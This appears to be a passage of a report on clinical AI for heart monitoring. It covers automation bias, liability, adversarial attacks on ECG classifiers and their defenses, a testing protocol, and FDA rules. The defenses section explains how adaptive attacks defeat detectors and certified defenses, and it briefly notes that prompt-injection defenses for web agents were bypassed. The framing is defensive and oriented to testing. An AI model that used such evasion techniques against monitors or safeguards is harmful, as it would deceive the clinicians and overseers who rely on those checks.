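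Heatmaps also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant.

Explanations in words have been more successful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The last column covers cases where both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

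| Output from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first choice | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

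Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but GPT-4 was also more accurate in that format, which may explain some of the gain. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer significant.

The result for ranked lists is more worrying. Doctors use such lists themselves to avoid settling on an answer too early, but these radiologists followed the first choice 80% of the time when it was wrong, perhaps because a list looks as if someone has already weighed the alternatives. However, each format produced only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

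*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct, so it could not detect this kind of harm. *ECG-XPLAIM* cites a review of explainable AI in cardiology in which 43% of studies did not assess the quality of their explanations at all, and only 11% involved clinicians in assessing it.

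Telling clinicians when to be suspicious may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But if someone had falsified the patient's readings before any of the models received them, all three might rate the same wrong answer highly.

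A simpler option is to have the software withhold its output when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice but led to more missed cases. That fits the eye-tracking result, since clinicians may take the absence of output to mean that nothing is wrong.

### Loss of skill

A clinician who gets used to AI may perform worse without it. Sánchez found direct evidence of this in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They studied four endoscopy centers in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible adenomas. They counted how often 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma during colonoscopies without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

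The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21% of the earlier rate. The drop remained after adjustment for other factors.

The study compared two periods without random assignment, so the patients may have differed between the periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts, and nobody has repeated the study with doctors who read ECGs or nurses who watch monitors. If the effect is real, it would matter most when a hospital has to work without its software, as Michigan's did after switching off the sepsis alerts in 2020.

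### What clinicians say they trust

Interviews and surveys record what clinicians say would make them trust a tool. In *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, physicians doubted that results from controlled studies would carry over to everyday work. The study recommends testing with different ECG devices, poor signals, misplaced electrodes and rare conditions. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* lists bias, cybersecurity and unresolved liability among the reasons clinicians do not adopt AI. Physicians don't generally fear for their autonomy and tend to see AI as an assistant, according to a systematic review cited in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*.

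None of this shows whether clinicians rely on AI correctly. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* asked doctors whether explanations would build their confidence and make them more comfortable with AI. A doctor could truthfully answer yes and still follow wrong advice more often when given explanations. In the review of medical imaging, 97 surveyed clinicians rated heatmaps highly for trust and clarity, but a heatmap did not make the 35 neurosurgeons significantly more accurate.

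### Acting on a watch alert

Under cardiology guidelines, a pulse-based alert is a reason to test. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guidelines call for an ECG to confirm AF before treatment and accept a single-lead tracing. The 2023 US guidelines add that a clinician should read the tracing, whatever device recorded it. Doctors disagree more about what to do once an ECG has confirmed brief AF in someone who feels well.

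For example, a 70-year-old woman with high blood pressure and no symptoms might get an irregular-pulse alert from her watch. Her doctor would over-rely on the watch if he prescribed an anticoagulant that day, and might under-rely on it if he dismissed the alert because she feels fine. He records a twelve-lead ECG, which is normal. Atrial fibrillation (AF) comes and goes, so a normal ECG doesn't rule it out, and he asks her to wear an ECG patch for two weeks.

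Suppose a patient's ECG patch software reports three hours of atrial fibrillation (AF) in total. The doctor should check the tracing, because automatic readings are often wrong. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, a study of 526 patients, found some kind of error in about 39% of the readings, though many of the errors had nothing to do with AF. If the doctor sees another rhythm, or only interference, the patient has no confirmed AF and no reason to take an anticoagulant for it.

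If the tracing does show AF, the European guidelines use a point score to estimate her stroke risk. She gets one point for being between 65 and 74 and one for high blood pressure. The guidelines recommend an anticoagulant at two points or more, after a check for anything that makes bleeding more likely.

Anticoagulants prevent strokes in people with AF, which is the reason to treat her. But the LOOP and AMALFI screening trials suggest that three hours of AF in two weeks may be less dangerous than the AF doctors usually find, which is a reason to wait. In an invented but plausible example, 20 in 1,000 patients like her would have a stroke each year, and the drug would prevent two-thirds of those strokes, or about 13. If brief AF carries half that risk, the drug would prevent about seven. If the drug also causes eight serious bleeds, its benefit is clear in the first case and doubtful in the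 second. A stroke and a bleed are not equally bad, so her own view of the two risks should count.

### Who is liable

The law has not settled who is responsible when a clinician using an AI tool makes a wrong decision. Malpractice law, as Sánchez explains, defines negligence as a departure from customary care. Using AI is not yet customary, so declining to use it is not yet negligent. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. The developer and the hospital may also be responsible.

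NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol that Sánchez cites. Sokol advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason beyond the fact that the system produced it. For the woman with the watch, the doctor could write that he had seen AF on the patch tracing himself and that her stroke score was two.

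## Defenses against manipulation and how to test them

No single defense covers the whole path from sensor to decision, so a manufacturer has to combine several. For each defense, the table gives one attack it works against and one that gets past it.

| Defense | Works against | Fails against |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Someone who reads patient data from the radio link | Replay of an encrypted message |
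| Signed and numbered messages | Altered, replayed or reordered readings | A false signal at the sensor |
| Signal-quality and plausibility checks | Flat lines, spikes and impossible values | Replay of a genuine recording |
| Cross-checks between sensors | A change to one signal that another contradicts | Coordinated changes to both signals |
| Adversarial training | Small perturbations like those used in training | Larger or different perturbations, and replaced recordings |
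| Ensembles | An attack calculated on one of the models | An attack calculated on all of them |
| Abstention | Wrong answers to unusual inputs | An attacker who is content with no answer |
| Data provenance | Training examples from unknown sources | False labels from a trusted employee |

### Signatures and data provenance

A digital signature lets software check that a reading came from the right device and has not changed on the way. The sensor uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each reading, and sends the code with the reading. If an attacker changes a glucose value from 250 to 90, the code no longer matches, and the attacker can't calculate a new one without the key.

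The code should also cover a message number and the time of measurement. The software could then detect a replayed message by its old number and put late messages back in order. This should defeat the reordering attack on adaptive ECG monitors, as long as the attacker doesn't have the key. Vashagh and Vashagh, who devised that attack, want tests of such monitors to cover the order, delay and timing of feedback as well as altered inputs.

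A signature can't show whether a reading was false or came from the wrong person before the device signed it. If a man straps his watch to a friend with AF, the friend's ECG gets a valid signature. Anyone who takes over the device's firmware can also sign false readings. *Beyond Input Stability* lists firmware compromise and supply-chain attacks among the threats to wearable heart monitors.

Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from, who labeled it and whether anyone has changed it since. If a model starts to miss atrial fibrillation in one group of patients, the developer can trace the labels for that group, remove a suspect source and retrain. Provenance is better for tracing poisoning than for preventing it, because a dishonest technician with legitimate access also leaves a valid record. In federated learning, each hospital has to keep this record itself because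 the central server never receives the examples.

### Checks on the signal

Most monitors already filter the signal and reject stretches that are flat, saturated or full of motion noise. These checks catch accidents and clumsy attacks. But an attacker who knows which filters a device uses can account for them when calculating how to alter the signal. Chen and colleagues did this with two common ECG filters, and their perturbations still succeeded more than 99% of the time in simulation.

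More elaborate cleaning may not help either. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, compared several defenses against the smoothed ECG attack by Han and colleagues. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV and has a maximum of 1. The attack cut the score of an undefended network from 0.80 to 0.53. Median smoothing, a standard way to remove spikes, raised the score under attack only to 0.54. A method designed to strip adversarial noise from ECGs lowered the score under attack to 0.38, probably because it preserved the smooth perturbation along with the heartbeat. These results need confirmation from another team, since the preprint gives the wrong title and venue for the paper by Han and colleagues that it builds on.

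Cross-checks compare signals that come from the same heartbeat. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, a 2021 review, describes a detector by Cai and Venkatasubramanian that compared the ECG with arterial blood pressure. It detected even subtle changes to the shape of the ECG with over 90% accuracy, in both healthy people and patients. The ECG–PPG check in IoMT-SecAlarmBench caught only 7% of replays. The two results are compatible because a replayed signal has a normal shape. Measuring arterial pressure continuously usually requires a catheter, so the better-performing check isn't available on a watch. *Beyond Input Stability* argues that wearables need checks across several sensors, but presents this as an open research problem.

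### Adversarial training

Ordinary training reduces a model's average loss on the training recordings. Adversarial training attacks each recording first and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered version:

minimize over w: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(f_w(x + δ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

Here, w is the set of weights, and f_w is the model with those weights. The other symbols mean the same as in the attacker's formula, except that x is now a training recording.

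The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the developer solves the minimization outside them. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so developers approximate it with several steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Ten steps add about ten gradient calculations per recording, which makes training roughly ten times slower.

*Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG*, a 2020 study, measured how much this reduces ordinary accuracy. The researchers trained the same network with different limits and then attacked it with 100 steps of PGD. The limits use the study's own signal scale, not millivolts.

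| Training | Accuracy without an attack | Attack limit 0.01 | Attack limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.01 | 83% | 64% | 7% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.05 | 73% | 57% | 40% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.1 | 63% | 51% | 43% |

In this experiment, mild adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on unattacked recordings, but the model trained with the strongest version misclassified 17 more of them in every 100. One likely reason is that the model learns to ignore any feature small enough for an attacker to erase. The P wave is often only 0.1 or 0.2 mV tall, and its absence is one of the main signs of AF. A model trained to withstand changes of 0.1 mV may therefore stop relying on the P wave.

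Much of the lost accuracy came from protecting against attacks that a monitor may not need to withstand. Above a limit of 0.01, a person could hardly recognize the original ECG, so anyone who looked at the tracing would see that something was wrong. A regularization method, which penalizes a model during training for reacting strongly to small changes, did slightly better than mild adversarial training, with 83% accuracy without an attack and 67% at the 0.01 limit. *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports the same loss of accuracy without an attack on the public CPSC2018 collection. Its figures match those in the table to the nearest percentage point, so they probably describe the same models and don't independently confirm the result.

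The trade-off between accuracy and robustness extends beyond ECGs. *Active machine learning approach to adversarial training*, a 2026 paper on image classifiers, still calls it a fundamental challenge. The size of the trade-off varies, however. In the *CPR* comparison, adversarial training left the ordinary F1 score at 0.80 and raised the score under attack from 0.53 to 0.71, the best result of any defense. But the researchers trained and tested that model on the same kind of attack, which is the easiest case for the defense.

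A model trained to resist one kind of perturbation can still fail against another. In their SCAR experiments, Jia and Liao trained one network on PGD examples and another on SCAR's smooth, heartbeat-like examples. The PGD-trained network had 90.2% robustness against SCAR, but the SCAR-trained network had only 2.98% against PGD. A third network, trained on both, had 71.2% accuracy on unaltered recordings and 90.2% robustness. Because its robustness is higher than its accuracy, the robustness figure probably counts every recording whose predicted label the attack failed to change, even if that label was already wrong.

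Results for adults may not apply to children. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) makes this point about children with congenital heart disease, whose ECGs differ from those of adults. Its method focuses adversarial training on borderline recordings, which are the easiest to push into the wrong class.

### Ensembles and abstention

An ensemble combines the answers of several models, for example by majority vote. It helps when the models make different mistakes. But a perturbation calculated on one model may also fool the others (a transfer attack). An attacker who has copies of all the models can add their losses together and calculate one perturbation against the total.

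Abstention means that the software gives no answer when its confidence is low or it detects signs of tampering. Low confidence alone is a poor signal of an attack, since the network that Han and colleagues fooled gave some of its wrong labels with 100% confidence. Abstention also requires follow-up by someone else. If an attacker wants AF to go unnoticed, a result of "unable to classify" works nearly as well as "normal" unless the watch prompts the user to make a new recording or a clinician reads the tracing. A monitor that abstains often will create more follow-up work than staff can do.

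### Randomized smoothing and its guarantee

The defenses above may work against known attacks but fail against new ones. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a stated size can change the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved such a guarantee for a simple procedure in which the software makes many copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

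The guarantee holds for any perturbation with a total size below the certified radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise added to each sample.
- pA is the probability that the model gives a noisy copy the most common answer, and pB is the probability of the runner-up.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645.

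Total size here means the L2 size: square the change to every sample, add up the squares and take the square root.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 mV, and the model labels 95% of the noisy copies "AF" and 5% "normal". Then

R = (0.1/2) × (1.645 + 1.645) ≈ 0.164 mV

An attacker could change a single sample by the full 0.164 mV. Spreading the change evenly over the 3,000 samples of a ten-second recording would limit it to 0.164/√3,000, or about 0.003 mV, per sample.

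The guarantee works because a small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so most copies keep their label. Cohen and colleagues identified the least robust model that labels 95% of the original copies "AF". If the attacker shifts the recording by a distance d, that model still labels a share Φ(1.645 − d/σ) of the copies "AF", where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. This share falls to one half at d = 0.164 mV, beyond which the majority label may change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA, pB and σ alone.

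For an ECG, this radius is small. Researchers usually treat a change of up to 0.01 mV per sample as invisible, but changing all 3,000 samples by that much gives a total size of 0.55 mV, more than three times the certified radius. To cover it with the same 95% agreement, the developer would need to add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.33 mV, larger than a typical P wave. More noise usually lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 but only 12% at a radius of 3, and ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44%.

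The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the answer is right. A model that consistently calls a patient's AF "normal" will receive a certificate for that error. Replayed or replaced recordings differ from the original by far more than the radius, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The same is true of a recording shifted by a few hundredths of a second, because the tall main spikes no longer line up. If someone poisoned the training data, smoothing certifies whatever the poisoned model learned.

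Smoothing is also slow, because the software can't calculate pA exactly and has to estimate a lower limit from the noisy copies. Even if 100 out of 100 copies get the same label, the software can establish with 99.9% confidence only that pA is at least 93%. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more copies, and the model has to run once for each. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this the method's main weakness, and it matters most on devices with small batteries. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) describes how smoothing an ensemble can raise the lower limit on pA, but a conventional ensemble requires even more computation.

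### Attackers who know the defense

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences, including ensembles and detectors. They got past all thirteen, reducing accuracy substantially below what the original papers had claimed. Most of the defenses had withstood adaptive attacks by their own developers, who had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defense without working out how to change it for the new one.

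Some defenses only make the attacker's calculation harder. One of the thirteen replaced part of the network with a function that keeps the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then make the output jump, so the attacker can no longer use the gradient to decide how to change the input. The model appears secure because a PGD attack fails, but the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can look for them in other ways, such as trying many small changes and watching the outputs.

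Detectors have a different weakness. They rely on a difference between adversarial and genuine inputs, and an attacker who knows that difference can remove it. Tramèr and colleagues describe choosing a genuine input from another class and perturbing the attacked input until the network's internal values for the two match. For example, an attacker would perturb an ECG showing AF until it produced the same internal values as a particular normal ECG. A detector that examines those values would then have little basis for telling the two apart.

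Defenses for language models can also fail against attackers who adapt to them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study in which such attackers bypassed 12 defenses against prompt injection and related attacks.

A fair test therefore assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works. Even if a watch's software is secret, employees and suppliers already know how it works, and secrets leak. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses. They recommend starting with the simplest attack on the complete system and adding complexity only if that attack fails. A tester can also check the attack by removing the limit on how much it may change a recording. Without that limit, a working attack could turn any AF recording into a normal one, so if it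 still fails, the attack is faulty and its failure is not evidence that the defense works.

### CLARITY-AI 2.0

Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, present a recent defense for wearable ECG monitors. Their system, CLARITY-AI 2.0, calculates 40 features of each heartbeat, such as its width and the time since the last one, and classifies the beat with a model made of decision trees. A separate intrusion detector estimates the probability that someone is attacking the device. The system turns this into a trust score:

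T = 1 − p_attack

If T falls below a threshold τ (tau), the clinician sees a security warning next to the heart-rhythm result.

Khalid and colleagues state their threat model clearly, which many other papers do not. They assume an attacker who operates over the wireless network and can add noise, distort the timing of the ECG, inject or replay readings, or drain the battery. They exclude physical access to the device and tampering with its firmware or model, and they state that the detector isn't proof of clinical safety.

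But the evidence for the detector is weak. Khalid and colleagues tested it on two public datasets of attacks on medical devices, one with only network traffic and one that also includes data from the sensors and applications. A flood of messages makes network traffic look abnormal, but an altered ECG sent from a hacked phone might not. They show their results only in charts and give no value for τ, so a reader can't tell how many false warnings the detector would produce. They increased the intensity of the attacks, but they report no test against an attacker who knew about the detector and adapted to it.

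An adaptive test would look for a change to the ECG that alters the diagnosis while keeping p_attack low. The transfer attack in *Beyond Input Stability* worked on a tree-based classifier, even though decision trees have no gradient for an attacker to follow.

False warnings could be a problem even without an adaptive attacker. Suppose one recording in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of genuine recordings. In a million recordings, it would correctly flag nine or ten and wrongly flag about 10,000, so clinicians would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

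In a survey of 12 cardiologists, 11 agreed that the system's written explanations increased their trust in its predictions. The survey covered the explanations of heartbeats, not the security warnings, so it provides no evidence that the system resists attacks.

### A test protocol for an ECG monitor

No published standard appears to cover adversarial testing of an ECG monitor from start to finish. Some steps are based on general standards. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to assess possible harms and decide in advance which risks are acceptable. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends a threat model and security tests. The adversarial steps come from researchers' proposals and experiments, and a few follow from how alerts and software updates work.

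| Step | Example for a watch that detects AF from an ECG | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker controls the phone app and knows the model and its defenses, but can't change the watch's firmware | FDA guidance |
| Clinically harmful errors | Count AF labeled "normal" separately from a normal rhythm labeled "AF" | Published standard: ISO 14971 |
| Perturbation limits | Test at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 mV per sample, then with replaced recordings | Researchers' proposal: limits from Jia and Liao |
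| Adaptive attacks | Attack the complete software, including its filters and detector | Researchers' proposal: Tramèr and colleagues |
| Physical tests | Feed the altered signal into the electrodes of a real watch | Researchers' experiment: Ono and colleagues |
| Subgroup results | Report attack success by age, sex and existing heart disease | Partly standard: STARD-AI covers the description of patients, but not attack results |
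| Effect on PPV | Compare the watch with and without its defenses at a realistic prevalence | Neither: it follows from the PPV formula |
| Pass criteria | Set the highest acceptable rate of each harmful error before testing | ISO 14971 requires criteria, but the manufacturer chooses the numbers |
| Retesting after updates | Design new attacks after any change to the model, filters or sensor | Neither: a result applies only to the version tested |

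The three limits on how much an attack can change a recording are in millivolts, so a developer who rescales the signal before it enters the model has to convert them. The lowest limit represents an invisible attack, and the other two represent forgeries like SCAR's, which Jia and Liao want regulators to include in the approval process. A cardiologist can't tell from "ε = 0.01" alone what the attack would look like.

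**Files and devices.** Attacks on stored files test the model, while physical attacks also test the electrodes, electronics and timing. The results can be very different. For example, the adversarial beats by Ono and colleagues worked far better on stored recordings than on a volunteer. A device should not pass just because a physical attack worked poorly, since an attacker with better equipment might do better. The manufacturer should run both tests and report both results.

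**Effect on PPV.** A defense can make a monitor less accurate for every user, including people whom nobody attacks. In the earlier example of 10,000 watch wearers, 1% of whom had AF, the watch had a specificity of 99%. If adversarial training reduced that to 98%, false alerts would double from 99 to 198 and the PPV would fall from 49% to 32%.

The number of recordings limits what a test can show. If an attack fails on all of 300 atrial fibrillation recordings, the tester can be 95% confident that it would succeed on fewer than about 1% of similar ones (roughly 3 divided by 300). With 30 recordings from women over 80, the same result would only rule out success rates above about 10%. These figures apply only to the attacks tried. Someone may later devise a better one, which is another reason to repeat the test even when the software hasn't changed.

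### Whether to test for common faults first

Many researchers treat attacks as a minor part of robustness. Balendran and colleagues sorted the research into eight kinds of robustness, and robustness to deliberate attacks was only one. The others include robustness to missing data, wrong labels and a change of hospital. Mamun and colleagues concentrate on sensor failure, noisy labels, missing data and rare conditions. They describe an algorithm that significantly improved the accuracy of software for recognizing physical activity by reconstructing the input from a missing sensor.

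There is a strong case for putting common faults first, because nobody has publicly confirmed an adversarial attack on a clinical model in routine use, while loose electrodes and dropped connections happen every day. Some ordinary changes also do about as much damage as an attack. The F1 score of Jia and Liao's undefended network fell from 0.80 to 0.55 when they moved it from PTB-XL to another ECG collection, and to 0.53 under the smoothed attack on PTB-XL.

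Tests for common faults are also easy to run. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, a 2026 study, added noise to ECGs, changed their amplitude and shifted them in time. The model's accuracy stayed above 96%. Any developer could run such a test on stored recordings in an afternoon.

The main objection to these tests is that a model can pass them and still be easy to fool. Attackers also choose their targets, and by compromising one server they could alter readings from thousands of patients in the same harmful direction. A loose electrode affects one patient at a time and usually leaves visible signs.

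A defense that lowers ordinary accuracy is worthwhile only if attacks are common enough, and the 2020 ECG results allow a rough estimate of how common. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.05 lowered ordinary accuracy by 7 percentage points and raised accuracy under a 0.01 attack by 57 points. If every error counted equally, attackers would have to alter about 11% of all recordings for the gain to outweigh the loss. No consumer watch faces an attack rate close to this, although a model that approves insurance payments might attract far more attempts. Training with a limit of 0.01 did not reduce ordinary accuracy, so it would be worthwhile even if attacks were very rare.

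Several other defenses also detect accidental faults. Message numbers reveal a dropped connection as well as a replay, and a cross-check between sensors can catch a loose electrode. A manufacturer with a limited budget could start with these defenses and tests for common faults, then add tests with adaptive attacks before letting the software make a diagnosis or change a dose without a clinician's review.

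## United States rules

The FDA regulates a health monitor as a medical device only if it meets the legal definition of one. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device mainly by its intended use. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the definition, including software that supports a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, and some software that advises health professionals.

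The documents that apply to monitoring tools differ in legal force:

- A statute, such as the Cures Act, is binding law.
- A final guidance gives the FDA's current interpretation of the law. It binds neither the agency nor companies, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law.
- A draft guidance is a proposal for comment, which the FDA marks "not for implementation".
- A discussion paper asks for views before the FDA has written even a draft.

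### Blood pressure and oxygen as wellness data

A general wellness product is a low-risk product for healthy living. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a final guidance dated January 6, replaced the agency's 2019 policy on these products. The policy covers hardware such as watches as well as software, while the Cures Act exempts only software. Some of these products may legally be medical devices, but the FDA does not intend to check whether they are or to enforce the device rules on premarket review, manufacturing quality, or the reporting of injuries and malfunctions.

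The FDA used to treat products that measure blood pressure as devices because of the link between blood pressure and hypertension, as Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains. Under the new policy, a wearable may show blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or similar values if it meets six conditions:

1. It does not pierce the skin and is not an implant.
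2. It uses no technology that would need specific regulatory controls to be safe, such as a laser.
3. Its maker does not intend it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease.
4. Its maker does not intend it to replace a device that the FDA has authorized.
5. It does not prompt or guide specific clinical action.
6. It shows values that resemble clinical ones only if someone has validated them, for example through the manufacturer's own tests or published research.

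An oximeter for hikers and a wristband that shows blood pressure alongside sleep and pulse rate can both qualify. A glucose sensor with microscopic needles can't qualify, because it pierces the skin, even if the company sells it only to people without diabetes who want to see how food affects them.

Only the sixth condition concerns accuracy, and the FDA gives no figure for it. A law-firm analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site, calls the agency's expectations for validation unclear. Suppose a watch's blood pressure readings are right on average but scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. If a man's true upper reading is 145, about one in 15 of the watch's readings would fall below 130, the usual US cutoff for high blood pressure. It is unclear under the guidance whether that error rate is acceptable.

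A wellness product may also tell its user that seeing a health professional could help when a reading falls outside a range suitable for wellness use. But the FDA doesn't allow companies to name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold in the notification. Mondaq points out that the agency has not defined the suitable range, or explained how a company can recommend a visit without telling the user why. These limits could make a dangerous reading look unimportant, because a man with a blood pressure of 190/125, who may need urgent care, could get the same mild message as someone slightly outside the range.

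### When decision support is a device

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations. Under the Cures Act, it is not a device if it meets four criteria, and it has to meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that records signals from the body.
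2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional or makes recommendations to one.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's nonbinding interpretation of these criteria. The FDA published it on January 29 with a minor correction to the January 6 version.

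Software that analyzes an ECG normally fails the first criterion. The FDA interprets "pattern" as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, and an ECG tracing consists of thousands of voltage measurements in order. Software that looks for AF in the tracing therefore remains a device, even if a cardiologist checks every result. Five successive gaps between heartbeats are enough to count as a pattern. The FDA's other examples show how the criteria work together:

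| Software | Device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects AF in an ECG tracing | Yes | It analyzes a pattern and gives a specific diagnosis |
| Ranks treatments for AF that a monitor report has already diagnosed | No, if it meets the other criteria | It works from a diagnosis and offers options |
| Sounds an alarm for sepsis using a patient's medical information | Yes | The alarm is specific and urgent |
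| Alerts staff to deterioration from hourly oxygen and heart rate readings | Yes | The readings form a pattern and the alert is urgent |
| Predicts a heart failure admission from daily wearable readings | Yes | The prediction is specific and urgent |
| Suggests follow-up for lung disease from average daily steps | No, if the doctor can review the basis | It offers options and leaves time to consider them |

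How often a device takes readings seems to matter. The FDA treats hourly oxygen readings as a pattern but does not object to daily ones on that ground. It gives no cutoff between the two and acknowledges a continuum from a single sample to continuous recording.

Urgency matters because a professional needs time to review the software's reasoning, and the FDA notes that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules on software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would still oversee the same software if it predicted a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. The guidance's sepsis example describes the same kind of tool as the Epic Sepsis Model, but it does not decide that product's legal status.

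To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software and which data they used. The software should also warn the professional about missing or corrupted inputs. This information could help a hospital decide whether a tool suits its patients. It is less clear that it would help a doctor spot a wrong recommendation, since heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from biased AI in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

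The most substantial change in January concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still doesn't accept that such software meets the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. Mondaq warns that the FDA could reverse this policy. Lawyers otherwise see mostly continuity. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the new wording on patterns more a clarification than a real change.

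The CDS exemption does not cover software that advises patients or caregivers, and the FDA considers such software a device. A consumer chatbot could still avoid regulation if its maker intends it only for healthy living. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* lists wellness chatbots among the products whose status had become unclear. The January update explains how the wellness policy applies to wearables, but the report describes it as only a partial answer.

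### One watch with two claims

Suppose a company makes a watch that estimates blood pressure from a PPG. It could sell the same hardware in two ways.

| | "See how sleep affects your blood pressure" | "Warns you of possible hypertension" |
|---|---|---|
| Likely status | General wellness product | Medical device |
| What the user might see | 148/94, next to last night's sleep | A warning that names hypertension |
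| FDA review before sale | None, if the watch meets the policy's conditions | Normally required |
| Evidence of accuracy | The company validates the values but does not have to submit the results | The FDA reviews the evidence |
| Reports of injuries to the FDA | The FDA does not intend to enforce the requirement | The law requires them |

The first version could lose its wellness status through an advertisement or a single screen in the app, because the FDA considers both when it judges intended use. In July 2025, the agency sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a wearables maker, about its Blood Pressure Insights feature. According to National Law Review, the FDA alleged that the feature needed clearance, citing its daily blood pressure estimates and the phrase "medical grade". The 2026 policy allows such estimates under its six conditions, but a "medical grade" claim still disqualifies a product.

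An ECG function would be harder to market as a wellness feature, whatever its advertising claims, because the FDA lists devices that record and analyze ECGs among the products outside its wellness policy. If a watch combines wellness and medical device functions, the FDA reviews the device function and considers how the rest of the product affects it.

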